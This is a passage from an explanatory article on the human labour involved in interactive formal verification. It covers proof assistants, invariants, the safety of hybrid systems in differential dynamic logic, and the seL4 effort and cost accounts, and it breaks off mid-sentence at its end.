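# Human proof effort in interactive safety verification

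## What interactive verification is and what people do in it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. The system may be a program, a computer chip, or software together with the machine it controls. In interactive verification, a person builds the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step and shows what remains to be proved. The assistants that come up most often are Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean. Researchers have used such tools to verify the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel is the core program that controls everything else on a machine. The drawback of interactive verification is the amount of labour it takes. The standard example is seL4, which took about 20 person-years of proof work for 8,700 lines of C.

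### Testing and proof

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. The seL4 team's paper, *seL4*, has a one-line example of what this can miss:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Running the program with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 executes every line in both branches without an error. But x = −1, y = 0 causes a division by zero in the first branch, and x = 0, y = −1 causes one in the second.

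A proof that the line never divides by zero must show that y is not zero whenever x < y, and that x is not zero whenever x ≥ y. Neither claim is true, so the proof gets stuck at a step that points to the bad input. Once the programmer adds checks for zero, both claims can be proved with short arguments that cover all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit integers at once.

The paper counts two bugs in the line. There is arguably a third, because dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result too large for the type, which is undefined behavior in C. The proof just described would not reveal it, because a proof covers every input only for the property somebody wrote down, which here is the absence of division by zero.

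A proof also covers only what is in the model, and seL4's record gives some idea of how much that matters. The seL4 team finished its proof of functional correctness in 2009 and reports no defects of that kind in the verified code since. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proof leaves out, including start-up code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler. This is the project's own count, but the unverified configurations of the same kernel are a fair comparison, and those have had bugs. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check the assumptions and partly to check that the specification describes what they wanted.

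Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), in *QED at Large*, a survey of the field, cite independent testing of compilers in which a random test generator found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. Machine-written code can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, attached formal specifications to 500 real issues from Python projects and had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 fix them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were wrong on some input.

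### One small theorem

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) introduces Rocq with the textbook theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The full example follows, with the names changed slightly.

```
Theorem plus_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| m IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
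Qed.
```

The first line is the statement. It looks obvious but needs a proof because Rocq defines addition by recursion on the left-hand number: 0 + b is b, and (a + 1) + b is (a + b) + 1. Rocq can therefore reduce 0 + n to n by calculation, but it can't reduce n + 0, because which rule applies depends on whether n is zero.

`Proof` opens the proof, and the screen shows one open goal, which is the statement itself. The lines that follow are the proof script, and the commands in them are tactics. A tactic either fails or turns a goal into zero or more new goals, as the Lean textbook puts it for that system. Here `induction` replaces the goal with two:

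- 0 + 0 = 0
- S m + 0 = S m, given the assumption IH that m + 0 = m

(`S m` is Rocq's way of writing m + 1.) The tactic `reflexivity` closes the first goal, since both sides compute to 0. On the second, `simpl` applies the definition of addition, leaving S (m + 0) = S m. Then `rewrite IH` uses the assumption to replace m + 0 with m, leaving S m = S m, which `reflexivity` closes.

After the last goal is closed, Rocq still has to check the proof. The tactics have assembled a proof object, a complete record of the argument, and at `Qed` the kernel checks that object against the statement. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, and Ringer and colleagues treat having one as the defining feature of a proof assistant. As long as the kernel is sound, it rejects a wrong argument even if a tactic has bugs or a language model guessed at the script.

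Here the person supplied the statement and decided to use induction (trying `reflexivity` straight away fails). Everything after that was close to mechanical.

An axiom is a statement that the assistant accepts without proof. A placeholder, such as `sorry` in Lean or `Admitted` in Rocq, marks an unfinished step as assumed so that work can continue elsewhere. Experts routinely use placeholders while building a proof, which is fine as long as none remain in the finished version. Lean's `sorry` relies on a special axiom that can prove any statement, including a false one. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a proved theorem, but according to Lean's reference manual, the mark appears even when a lemma the theorem depends on still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. An ordinary finished proof lists at most three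 standard axioms. If the list includes an axiom somebody has added, trust in the theorem also depends on whether that axiom is sound.

Adding axioms can be legitimate. Ma and colleagues use them to summarise existing functions that a fix calls but does not change, because verifying all of those functions and everything they call would be infeasible. The resulting proof is real, but it depends on the summaries being correct.

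### Model checking, automated provers and proof assistants

Proof assistants are the most laborious way to verify something. Whether they are worth it depends on what the alternatives can handle.

A model checker takes a description of a system and explores every state the system can reach. It needs almost no human help, and when a property fails, it returns the steps that led to the failure. However, the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components with ten states each, for example, have 10²⁰ combinations. Programs with unbounded integers or memory can have infinitely many states, and most interesting questions about such programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Users can shrink the problem by leaving out detail, but then the checker may report failures that the real system does not have. In *From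 Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a memoir of two decades in the field, Donaldson (2026) doubts that AI makes much difference here, because even a clever language model cannot make a state space smaller.

Automated provers work on formulas, so one proof can cover infinitely many states. The most common kind is the SMT solver, which searches for values that would make a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data true. If it establishes that none exist, it has proved the formula's negation. Programmers mostly use these solvers through verification languages such as Dafny, Verus and F\*. The programmer annotates the code with what each function requires and guarantees, and with facts about its loops. The tool turns the annotations into formulas, which the solver tries to prove.

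This takes far less effort than a hand-built proof when it works, but when it fails, the programmer gets little indication of what to change. Donaldson also describes proofs that break when someone merely renames a variable or reorders two assertions, and cites engineers at Amazon Web Services for whom this brittleness grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

With a proof assistant, the user can carry out any argument they can spell out in its logic, including arguments about infinite state spaces or intricate mathematics, but they have to supply the detail. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, in which automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express, and interactivity does the reverse. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because proof assistants also contain a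 good deal of automation. Lean's `grind` tactic, for example, finishes many routine goals without help.

### Six tasks

"Writing a proof" can be divided into six kinds of work, and a tool that takes over one of them may not help with the others.

1. Writing the specification, the formal statement of what the system must do or never do.
2. Building the model, the formal description of the thing the proof is about. For software this includes the rules of the programming language. For a car or a train it also includes equations of motion, which make it a hybrid system and call for a specialised logic such as differential dynamic logic (dL).
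3. Finding invariants and intermediate lemmas, the facts that connect the model to the specification.
4. Writing the proof script, the tactics that carry the argument through.
5. Reviewing the result: reading the proved statement, its definitions and its axioms, and judging whether they mean what everyone thinks they mean.
6. Maintaining the proof when the code, the specification or the proof assistant changes.

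Published workflows divide the work in a similar way. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) has separate stages for formalisation, function contracts, invariants and proof construction, and a person reviews the verification target and gives strategic direction.

Much of the invention has gone into the third task, which a simple example illustrates. Suppose a counter x starts at 0 and increases by 2 at every step, and the safety property is that x never equals 7. The property is true, but the obvious proof fails. That proof would show that "x is not 7" holds at the start and that every step preserves it, but a step from 5, where it holds, leads to 7. The counter never reaches 5, but "x is not 7" does not rule that value out.

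The solution is to prove the stronger claim that x is always even. Zero is even, adding 2 keeps an even number even, and no even number is 7. The claim "x is even" is an invariant. The specification doesn't mention evenness, so someone had to think of it. For a real system, the invariant may include dozens of conditions about data structures, and every operation has to preserve all of them. The seL4 team spent 80% of the effort in its first large proof step on establishing such conditions.

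Maintenance is easy to overlook because it begins after the proof is finished. Bayazıt and colleagues ran part of their study on a library of Rocq proofs about Haskell code, and had to use a version of Rocq first released in 2019 because most of the library no longer works on later ones. Changes to the program itself can do more damage to a proof than changes to Rocq. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in a 1979 critique, which Donaldson quotes, that there is no reason to expect a modified program to be any easier to verify than the original.

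In practice people do not work through the list from top to bottom. For *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) watched 30 Rocq and Lean users for about an hour each as they worked on their own projects. Fourteen realised mid-proof that the statement they were proving needed revision, and fifteen realised that they needed a new lemma. Two had reached the goal "False", which nobody can prove, and traced it back to a mistake in what they had set out to show. One spent half an hour rewriting a statement, stepping into the proof after each attempt to see whether it got further. So some of the time people spend on a proof script goes into debugging the specification. A machine that takes over the script may also do that debugging, or it may skip it.

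Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, measured the division of time by logging every edit that eight experts made on small exercises in Verus and F\*. The Verus users, who were given working code at the start, spent around 60% of their time on proof. The F\* users spent 55–65% on specification and proof together, which are hard to separate in that language. The exercises took under an hour, came with a clear description of the problem, and involved no later maintenance, so the study probably understates the share of time spent on the first and last tasks on the list.

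### Which task is the bottleneck?

If the 60% figure held for a whole project and a machine took over all of that work, expert time would fall by a factor of 2.5. It would fall further only if one of the other tasks also took less expert time. The question is therefore which of the six tasks limits how much people can verify, and whether removing that limit would just make another task the limit.

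Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once proving is automatic, the challenge will move to defining the specification, since a proof checker rejects bad proofs but cannot check whether the proved property is the one people cared about. Kleppmann counts this as progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. *AuXSpec* (2026) also treats specification as the barrier that matters more as models improve at code and proof, but says it takes substantial expertise and effort.

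The main disagreement is about how hard specification is. Donaldson recalls an old argument that its mathematics is easy enough for any practising engineer, but reports finding it harder. Some cases support Donaldson's view. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check recent research mathematics in Lean, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem.

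The test by Ma and colleagues also supports the harder view. Given a correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of the issues, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specifications, the gain disappeared, and only 56% of them passed an adversarial audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

That result comes from software issues, which start as vague complaints in ordinary language, and it may not carry over to other systems. For a train, the specification can be as short as "The train never passes the stop signal", and the hard part may well be modeling its brakes.

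## Why safety proofs for physical systems need human invention

Suppose a car must stop before an obstacle. The specification is one line, x ≤ m, where x is the car's position and m is the obstacle's. The car travels at speed v, brakes at rate b and can accelerate at rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Proving that the car is safe takes about a page of school algebra and one idea, the invariant. Software can do the algebra, but some well-known theorems seem to rule out software that can also find the invariant, at least in general.

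### The car as a program

Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, models cars like this one as hybrid programs. These are ordinary programs with one extra instruction that makes the variables follow a differential equation for a while.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set x to the value of e |
| `?Q` | Continue only if Q is true; otherwise discard this run |
| `α ; β` | Run α, then β |
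| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| `α*` | Run α any number of times, including zero |
| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | Follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

The car's program is:

```
( ( (?χ ; a := A) ∪ a := −b ) ;
  t := 0 ;
  {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*
```

In each round the controller either accelerates or brakes. It may accelerate only if the test χ succeeds, and finding a suitable χ is part of the task. Then the car moves, with its position changing at rate v and its speed at rate a. The clock t limits this motion to at most ε seconds, so that the controller can act again. The condition v ≥ 0 is included because braking does not make a car roll backwards.

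The program does not fix which permitted option the controller picks, or how soon within the ε seconds it picks again. One proof therefore covers every controller that accelerates only when χ holds.

Differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic behind the proof assistant KeYmaera X, adds a way to make claims about such programs. The formula [α]φ means that after every run of α, φ holds. Its counterpart ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. A run of the car program can end at any moment of the motion, so "after every run" amounts to "at all times" here. The safety claim is

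start → [car] x ≤ m

where "start" stands for the assumptions about the initial state.

### Finding the invariant

To prove that φ holds after any number of rounds of a loop, dL's loop rule asks for an invariant J and three proofs:

- The starting assumptions imply J.
- If J holds, it still holds after one more round, or in symbols, J → [α]J.
- J implies φ.

The safety property itself, x ≤ m, fails the middle condition, so it cannot serve as J even though it is the obvious candidate. A car travelling at 20 m/s one metre short of the obstacle satisfies x ≤ m but is about to crash. The counter in the previous section had the same problem with "x is not 7".

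What the controller really has to preserve is the ability to stop. Braking from speed v at rate b takes v/b seconds and covers v²/2b metres. With v = 20 m/s and b = 5 m/s², that is 4 seconds and 40 metres. The car can still stop in time if v²/2b is at most the remaining distance m − x, which gives the invariant

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

The condition implies x ≤ m, because v² is never negative. It must also be among the starting assumptions, because no controller can stop a car in time if it is already too close. Platzer shows that if v ≥ 0 and b > 0, the condition holds if and only if braking from now on keeps the car at or before m.

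### One round of the loop

That leaves the middle condition, and here dL's axioms do most of the work:

- [α ∪ β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ ∧ [β]φ.
- [α ; β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ.
- [?Q]φ is equivalent to Q → φ.
- [x := e]φ(x) is equivalent to φ(e).

Each axiom removes one program symbol, and the shape of the formula determines which axiom to use. Applying them to the car leaves two claims about the differential equation, one for braking and one for accelerating. This equation has a simple solution. After s seconds at acceleration a, the speed is v + as and the position is x + vs + as²/2. Another axiom replaces the equation with that solution, for every possible s.

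For braking, a = −b, and the invariant must hold for the new speed and position:

(v − bs)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vs + bs²/2).

Multiplying out gives v² − 2bvs + b²s² on the left and 2b(m − x) − 2bvs + b²s² on the right. The terms with s cancel, leaving the invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x), so braking preserves it.

For accelerating, a = A, and the requirement is

(v + As)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vs − As²/2),

which rearranges to 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(As² + 2sv). The right-hand side grows with s, so the worst case is s = ε, the longest the controller might have to wait. The test for accelerating is therefore

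χ: 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

With A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, a car that accelerates from 20 m/s for half a second covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 44.1 m to stop, for a total of 54.35 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, therefore still has room to brake but must not accelerate.

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for the predecessor of KeYmaera X, derives the same condition and compares it with an easier model. In that model the controller reacts the instant the car reaches its last safe braking point, so the 40 m is enough. The proof is simpler, but such a controller is hard or impossible to build because its sensors would have to measure continuously. The tutorial also warns against adding a fixed safety margin to the easier model, because the extra distance needed grows with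 speed. It is 14.35 m at 20 m/s and 28.35 m at 40 m/s.

Platzer's survey has x − m in χ where it should have m − x. This error makes the left-hand side negative whenever the car has not reached the obstacle, so the car can never accelerate before reaching it. The safety theorem is still true, and a proof assistant would accept a proof of it.

The test χ didn't need a separate idea, because the condition for accelerating follows algebraically from the invariant. Even the invariant can be found from a failed proof. Quesel and colleagues gave KeYmaera a version of the car with no restriction on accelerating and no assumption about its initial distance from the stop sign. The proof stopped at a formula that can be rearranged to show that the braking distance must fit within the remaining distance. KeYmaera also produced a counterexample, in which a car 23 m before the stop sign at 986 m/s accelerates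 for a tenth of a second and ends up 75.79 m past it.

### Equations without a usable solution

The car's differential equation has a polynomial solution, but many differential equations do not. For example, an aircraft circling the origin might follow x′ = −y, y′ = x. The solution involves sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every arithmetic question that includes them.

For these cases, dL has a rule that a quantity stays constant if its derivative along the motion is zero. For the aircraft, the derivative of x² + y² is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so its distance from the centre never changes. Nobody has to solve the differential equation to prove this. The formula x² + y² = r² is a differential invariant. A similar rule covers inequalities.

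The braking car has a differential invariant too. The derivative of v² + 2bx is 2v(−b) + 2bv = 0, so this quantity stays constant while the car brakes. The loop invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is equivalent to v² + 2bx ≤ 2bm.

Checking these derivatives is routine, but a person or program must first propose x² + y² or v² + 2bx. Harder problems may need several such facts, each relying on the ones before it. They may also need to be split into cases. If x′ = x, for example, then x never changes sign, so a proof can treat negative, zero and positive values separately. *Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a split of this kind produced three cases, two of which contained no unsafe states and needed no further work.

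The work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | In the car proof | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Take apart choices, sequences, tests and assignments | The four axioms above | Machine, unaided |
| Solve a simple differential equation | x + vs + as²/2 | Machine, unaided |
| Choose a loop invariant | v² ≤ 2b(m − x) | An idea |
| Choose an invariant for an equation with no usable solution | Not needed | An idea |
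| Choose a helpful split into cases | Only the program's own accelerate/brake choice | An idea |
| Settle the remaining arithmetic | The inequalities in s | Machine in principle; sometimes a person has to simplify first |

KeYmaera X divides the work between user and software in much the same way. Its tactic for decomposing programs stops for user input when it reaches a loop or a differential equation (Mitsch and Platzer, 2017, *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*). A more automated tactic generates and tries its own invariants, and stops only when none of them works. The user may need to add little. In an example from *KeYmaera X*, by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, the goal is to prove that a car which can only accelerate or coast never goes backwards. The user enters the invariant v ≥ 0, and a general search tactic can complete the proof.

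### What no prover can do

The safety of hybrid programs is not even semidecidable, which means that no algorithm can eventually answer yes for every safe program and never for an unsafe one, even if it may run forever on unsafe programs. Any prover that never proves a falsehood will therefore miss some true safety claims, however long it runs.

After x := 0 ; (x := x + 1)* runs, x can be any natural number and nothing else, so the formula [x := 0 ; (x := x + 1)*]φ means that φ is true of every natural number. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) use this to show that no set of proof rules for such formulas is complete. With a complete set, a prover could confirm every true formula, including those stating that a polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. A simple search finds a solution whenever there is one. Running the two side by side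 would determine whether any such equation has a solution, but by Matiyasevich's theorem, no algorithm can do that.

Differential equations cause the same problem even without a loop. The zeros of a sine wave are evenly spaced, so a differential equation whose solution is a sine wave can also be used to count.

The axioms of dL eventually remove the programs from a proof, leaving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Alfred Tarski showed that this theory is decidable. The method eliminates the quantified variables one after another. For example, when a is not zero, "there is an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4ac ≥ 0.

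A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Mitsch and Platzer note that the running time of practical implementations grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If a formula with n variables took 2^(2^n) steps, four variables would need 65,536 steps and six would need about 18 quintillion. The accelerating car has seven variables: x, v, m, b, A, ε and s. This growth is a worst case, and the procedure works on many practical examples, but it explains why people who verify hybrid systems are careful about adding variables.

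Quesel and colleagues discuss a more realistic model of brakes that would add five variables, with terms for brake torque, the car's mass, static and rolling friction, and air drag. They instead assume only that the braking rate lies between a minimum and a maximum, which adds one variable. The simpler model still covers the realistic one if the bounds are right. Choosing what to leave out also takes invention, and is arguably as important as finding the invariant.

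### Relative completeness

dL cannot prove every true formula, but Platzer proved that its rules are complete relative to differential equations. This means that, given every true fact about differential equations alone as axioms, the rules could derive every true dL formula. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) explains relative completeness in general as a guarantee that proving something about programs is "no harder" than proving something in the underlying theory.

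The theorem guarantees that if the car is safe in the model, the rules can prove it by taking the program apart piece by piece, and dL can express whatever invariants the proof needs. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find those invariants. It also assumes facts about differential equations that no algorithm can list in full.

Later results have narrowed the gap. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a theorem that dL can prove or refute any proposed invariant of differential equations, provided the invariant consists of polynomial equations and inequalities. A safety proof can still fail in theory if the system needs an invariant that polynomials cannot express, and in practice if the computations are too large.

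Abou El Wafa and Platzer went further for claims that something can happen, such as that the car can reach a given point. They call a claim robust if small enough changes in the values do not make it false, and they proved that dL can establish every true robust claim of this kind without an outside stock of facts. The restriction to robust claims is minor. It means writing x < m instead of x ≤ m, and replacing a test like v = 0, which no sensor could carry out exactly, with a test that v is in a narrow range. But a safety claim is about all runs, and for such claims the result covers only programs without loops whose motion stays within fixed bounds. The car's controller repeats indefinitely, so the result does not cover its safety claim.

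### Does undecidability show that people are needed?

Mitsch and Platzer say that tools need ways for people to intervene "due to undecidability". Undecidability means that every prover misses some true claims, but it doesn't show that any claim about a real car or train is among them. The formulas used to prove undecidability encode number theory, and few brake controllers do that. Undecidability also doesn't show that people can do better than provers, because the same limit applies to people if a computer could in principle imitate human reasoning.

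Many physical systems can be verified without human help. Quesel and colleagues list the European Train Control System and an aircraft collision-avoidance manoeuvre among the systems that KeYmaera could verify fully automatically. Safety is also decidable for some restricted classes, such as systems whose only continuous variables are clocks.

A better argument for asking a person for the invariant is that they often know it already. A braking controller works because an engineer made sure that the car can always stop, and that property is the invariant. The engineer invented it while designing the controller, so it only has to be written down for the proof. Quesel and colleagues therefore recommend writing invariants into the model as part of the design. This helps less when the verifier did not design the system, or when the invariant has to describe a subtle feature of the motion that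 the designer never thought about.

### Automatic invariant generation

A simple algorithm finds a polynomial invariant whenever one exists. It tries formulas of every possible shape, with unknown coefficients, and uses the decision procedure for real arithmetic to check whether any choice of coefficients works. Sogokon and colleagues call this quite impractical, because every coefficient counts as another variable and the running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A single quadratic polynomial in 16 variables has 153 coefficients.

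Their tool, Pegasus, uses faster methods that do not always succeed. KeYmaera X calls it when it cannot prove a claim about a differential equation directly. One method looks for quantities that the motion conserves, and the braking car shows how it works. Start with a general quadratic in x and v:

c₁x + c₂v + c₃x² + c₄xv + c₅v².

Its rate of change while braking is

c₁v − bc₂ + 2c₃xv + c₄(v² − bx) − 2bc₅v.

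For this to be zero at every position and speed, c₂, c₃ and c₄ must be zero and c₁ must equal 2bc₅. Up to scaling, the only solution is v² + 2bx. So we can find the idea behind the car proof by solving a few linear equations, without any insight into stopping distances.

Another method looks for a barrier, a function that is at most zero in every initial state, is positive in every unsafe one, and can never change from non-positive to positive as the system moves. Pegasus searches for barriers with numerical solvers, whose answers can be slightly wrong. Sogokon and colleagues show a candidate that looks valid in a small plot but fails further out. Such errors don't compromise the final proof, because KeYmaera X's kernel checks every proposal.

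Pegasus runs its methods in sequence, starting with those that need little computation, and each method can use earlier results. Sogokon and colleagues tested it on 150 safety problems from the literature. The combination solved 16 that no single method could. Finding the invariant almost always took longer than checking it, which fits the theory.

The test provides less evidence about whole systems, because each problem has a differential equation, a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states, but no controller and no loop. About two thirds of the problems have only two or three variables, and where a source paper gave no initial or unsafe states, the researchers made up their own. They say a larger collection is needed. The car's loop invariant happens to be the same formula as the invariant of its braking motion, so a tool that handles only the motion still finds it. A controller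 with several modes may need an invariant that covers all of them, and Pegasus does not look for such invariants.

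## What hand-written proofs have cost

The seL4 project has the best record of the effort people put into invariants and proof scripts. Its developers finished the first full proof in July 2009, published several different totals for the effort, and then studied the project's history for a way to predict it. Other software projects have less detailed records. For cyber-physical systems, the available figures count proof steps and solved problems, not hours.

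### The seL4 accounts

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and none of the assembly. The proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including some that a program generated. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, puts the hand-written part at 165,000 lines in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025).

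The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification describes what each system call must do. The executable specification, which a translator produced from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. The team proved that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows (the design proof), and that the C code does only what the executable specification allows (the code proof).

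Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the final accounting:

| Work | Person-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and programming seL4 | 2.2 | Rough estimate |
| Reusable frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 | Rough estimate |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 | Rough estimate |
| Design proof | 8 | Rough estimate |
| Code proof | 3 | Rough estimate |
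| Later: proof of a faster message-passing routine | 0.4 | Weekly count |
| Later: security proofs | 4.1 | Weekly count |
| Later: proof about the compiled program | 2 | Rough estimate |
| Later: configuration language and its proof | 2 | Weekly count |

The first five rows add up to 22.7 person-years, and most of the commonly quoted totals cover part of that work. The figure of "about 20" covers the proof and its tools. The figure of "about 12", or 11 in later sources, covers the proof about seL4 itself, without the tools.

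Klein (2010), in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, used the older figure of 25 person-years for the whole seL4 project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Slides from NICTA (2010), the team's Australian institute, split it into about 2 person-years of design, 12 of kernel verification and 10 of frameworks. By 2012, a magazine-style article had turned the figure into a claim that verified software costs 25 times as much as software with no testing or quality control. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, replied on the seL4 mailing list that the 2014 paper should now be the authority.

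The team also estimated how much effort a repeat would take. Klein thought in 2010 that the same people could verify a similar code base in 10 person-years, or perhaps 8. The 2014 paper gives 8 person-years for a new kernel, including 6 for the proof. These estimates assume that the tools and experience already exist, so they are of little use in predicting the effort for a team that has neither.

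The best-known totals are less exact than they look, because they all come from what the paper calls "rough, conservative estimates", although the team did count every contributor's effort week by week for some of the later proofs.

These figures also cover more than proving. The design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the code proof started in earnest, and the proof then found another 144. Without a proof, a team would have had to spend some of that time debugging, or else ship the bugs. Waiting took time too, and *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) quotes one team member who reckoned to have spent weeks over the years waiting for Isabelle.

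Invariants are the largest identifiable item in the 11 person-years spent on the proof about seL4 itself. They took 80% of the effort on the design proof, or 6.4 person-years, which is more than half of the 11. The accounts don't separate inventing an invariant from proving that every operation preserves it, so we can't use them to estimate how much effort a machine would save by doing only one of these.

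### What the tools bought

Nine of the 22.7 person-years (40%) went into things that other projects could use, including a translator from C to Isabelle, a precise model of computer memory, and libraries of facts about fixed-size machine words.

The team reused the finished correctness proof to prove integrity, the property that no program can change data without permission. They only had to reason about the abstract specification, because the existing proofs extend the result to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimates that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

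Confidentiality was harder and took 40.7 person-months. Nearly half of that went into making the abstract specification deterministic and repairing the proofs that this change broke. The team estimates that a direct proof about the C code would take at least 20 person-years. Nobody has attempted the direct proofs, so the savings are the team's own estimates and may favor its method. Still, 7.4 person-months for a security proof is a small effort by the standards of the original project.

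The seL4 proof and its tools took about nine times as much effort as writing the kernel, but the ratio is smaller when the whole project is compared with conventional development. A standard formula estimates that developing a kernel of this size conventionally would take 4 person-years. seL4 took 22.7 person-years in total, nearly six times as much, and repeating the project would take an estimated 8, or twice as much.

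The published costs per line need even more careful reading. Klein gave about $700 per line in 2010, counting all 25 person-years, whereas the 2014 paper gives $362 per line, counting 22.7 person-years. For 8,700 lines, these figures imply roughly $240,000 and $140,000 per person-year, so most of the drop comes from a lower price for labour.

Both papers compare the result with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security rather than whether the program does everything its specification requires.

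### Other software projects

The proof effort for CompCert is hard to compare with that for seL4. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) list CompCert among the landmark proofs of recent years but give no effort figure for it. They note that people have done little to gather such data, and that differences between verification frameworks make the results hard to compare directly. A compiler is also a different kind of program from a kernel, so a lower total for CompCert would not necessarily mean that its developers worked more efficiently.

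BilbyFs, a file system from the same research group, is a better comparison, at least in subject. The developers wrote it in Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that the translation is correct. People then had to reason only about the Cogent program, and they no longer had to prove many of the low-level invariants that seL4 needed, such as that objects in memory do not overlap. Klein and colleagues report 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. That would be 58% less effort, but they claim a reduction of only a third to a half. The BilbyFs proof covers two key operations, and completing it might reveal further invariants.

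Such comparisons rarely include unfinished projects, although those cost money too. In the late 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to verify the kernel of its Secure Unix. After 5 person-years it had completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the implementation proofs. The Verisoft XT project set out to prove the full functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), but eventually gave up and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor instead. An average over finished proofs leaves out the chance of failure, so it would understate what a new project should expect to spend.

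The teams were also unusual. The people who verified seL4 also built many of the tools they used, and they could ask the kernel's designers to change code that was hard to verify. A company with an existing product and no proof engineers would start from a much worse position.

### Can anyone predict the cost?

A manager commissioning a proof needs to estimate the effort before the work starts. Ordinary software projects sometimes use function points, which measure a program's size by what it does for its users. For seL4's system calls, however, *Proof Engineering* shows a correlation of only 0.19 between function points and lines of C. One reason is a complicated routine for recursive deletion, which adds a lot of code to a few system calls but hardly any function points. The length of the formal specification correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95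 for the executable one.

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) then compared proof size with effort. They took nine pieces of work from the seL4 project, mostly proofs but also some specifications, and reconstructed part of the effort from logs, meeting notes and progress reports. The best-fitting line was

effort = 9.98 + 3.35 × size,

with effort in person-weeks and size in thousands of lines. Beyond the fixed overhead of about ten weeks, one person produced roughly 300 lines of finished proof a week. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914).

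The fit is very good, but it depends heavily on the design proof, which at 96,600 lines is nearly twice as long as the next largest. Without it, the slope falls from 3.35 to 2.1 and R² to 0.73. Four of the nine effort figures, including those for the two largest proofs, are also rough estimates from the table above, converted at 46 weeks to the year. The formula is furthest off for the executable specification. It predicts 30 person-weeks, but the specification took 92, because that figure includes two years of programming the Haskell prototype.

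Staples and colleagues also compared 24 individual contributions and found no evidence that experience with Isabelle, formal methods, operating systems or the project itself affected effort. Everyone in the sample was working on one of the most advanced verification projects in the world, so this doesn't show that beginners are as fast as experts. For newcomers, *Proof Engineering* rates learning Isabelle as easy and learning about microkernels as "not too bad", but finding one's way around 500,000 lines of existing proof as hard.

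A more basic problem with the formula for a manager is that nobody knows the length of a proof in advance. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, tried to predict it from the statement being proved. They analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They measured the size of a statement by the number of distinct definitions it involves, and the size of its proof by the total number of lines needed to establish it.

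In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size:

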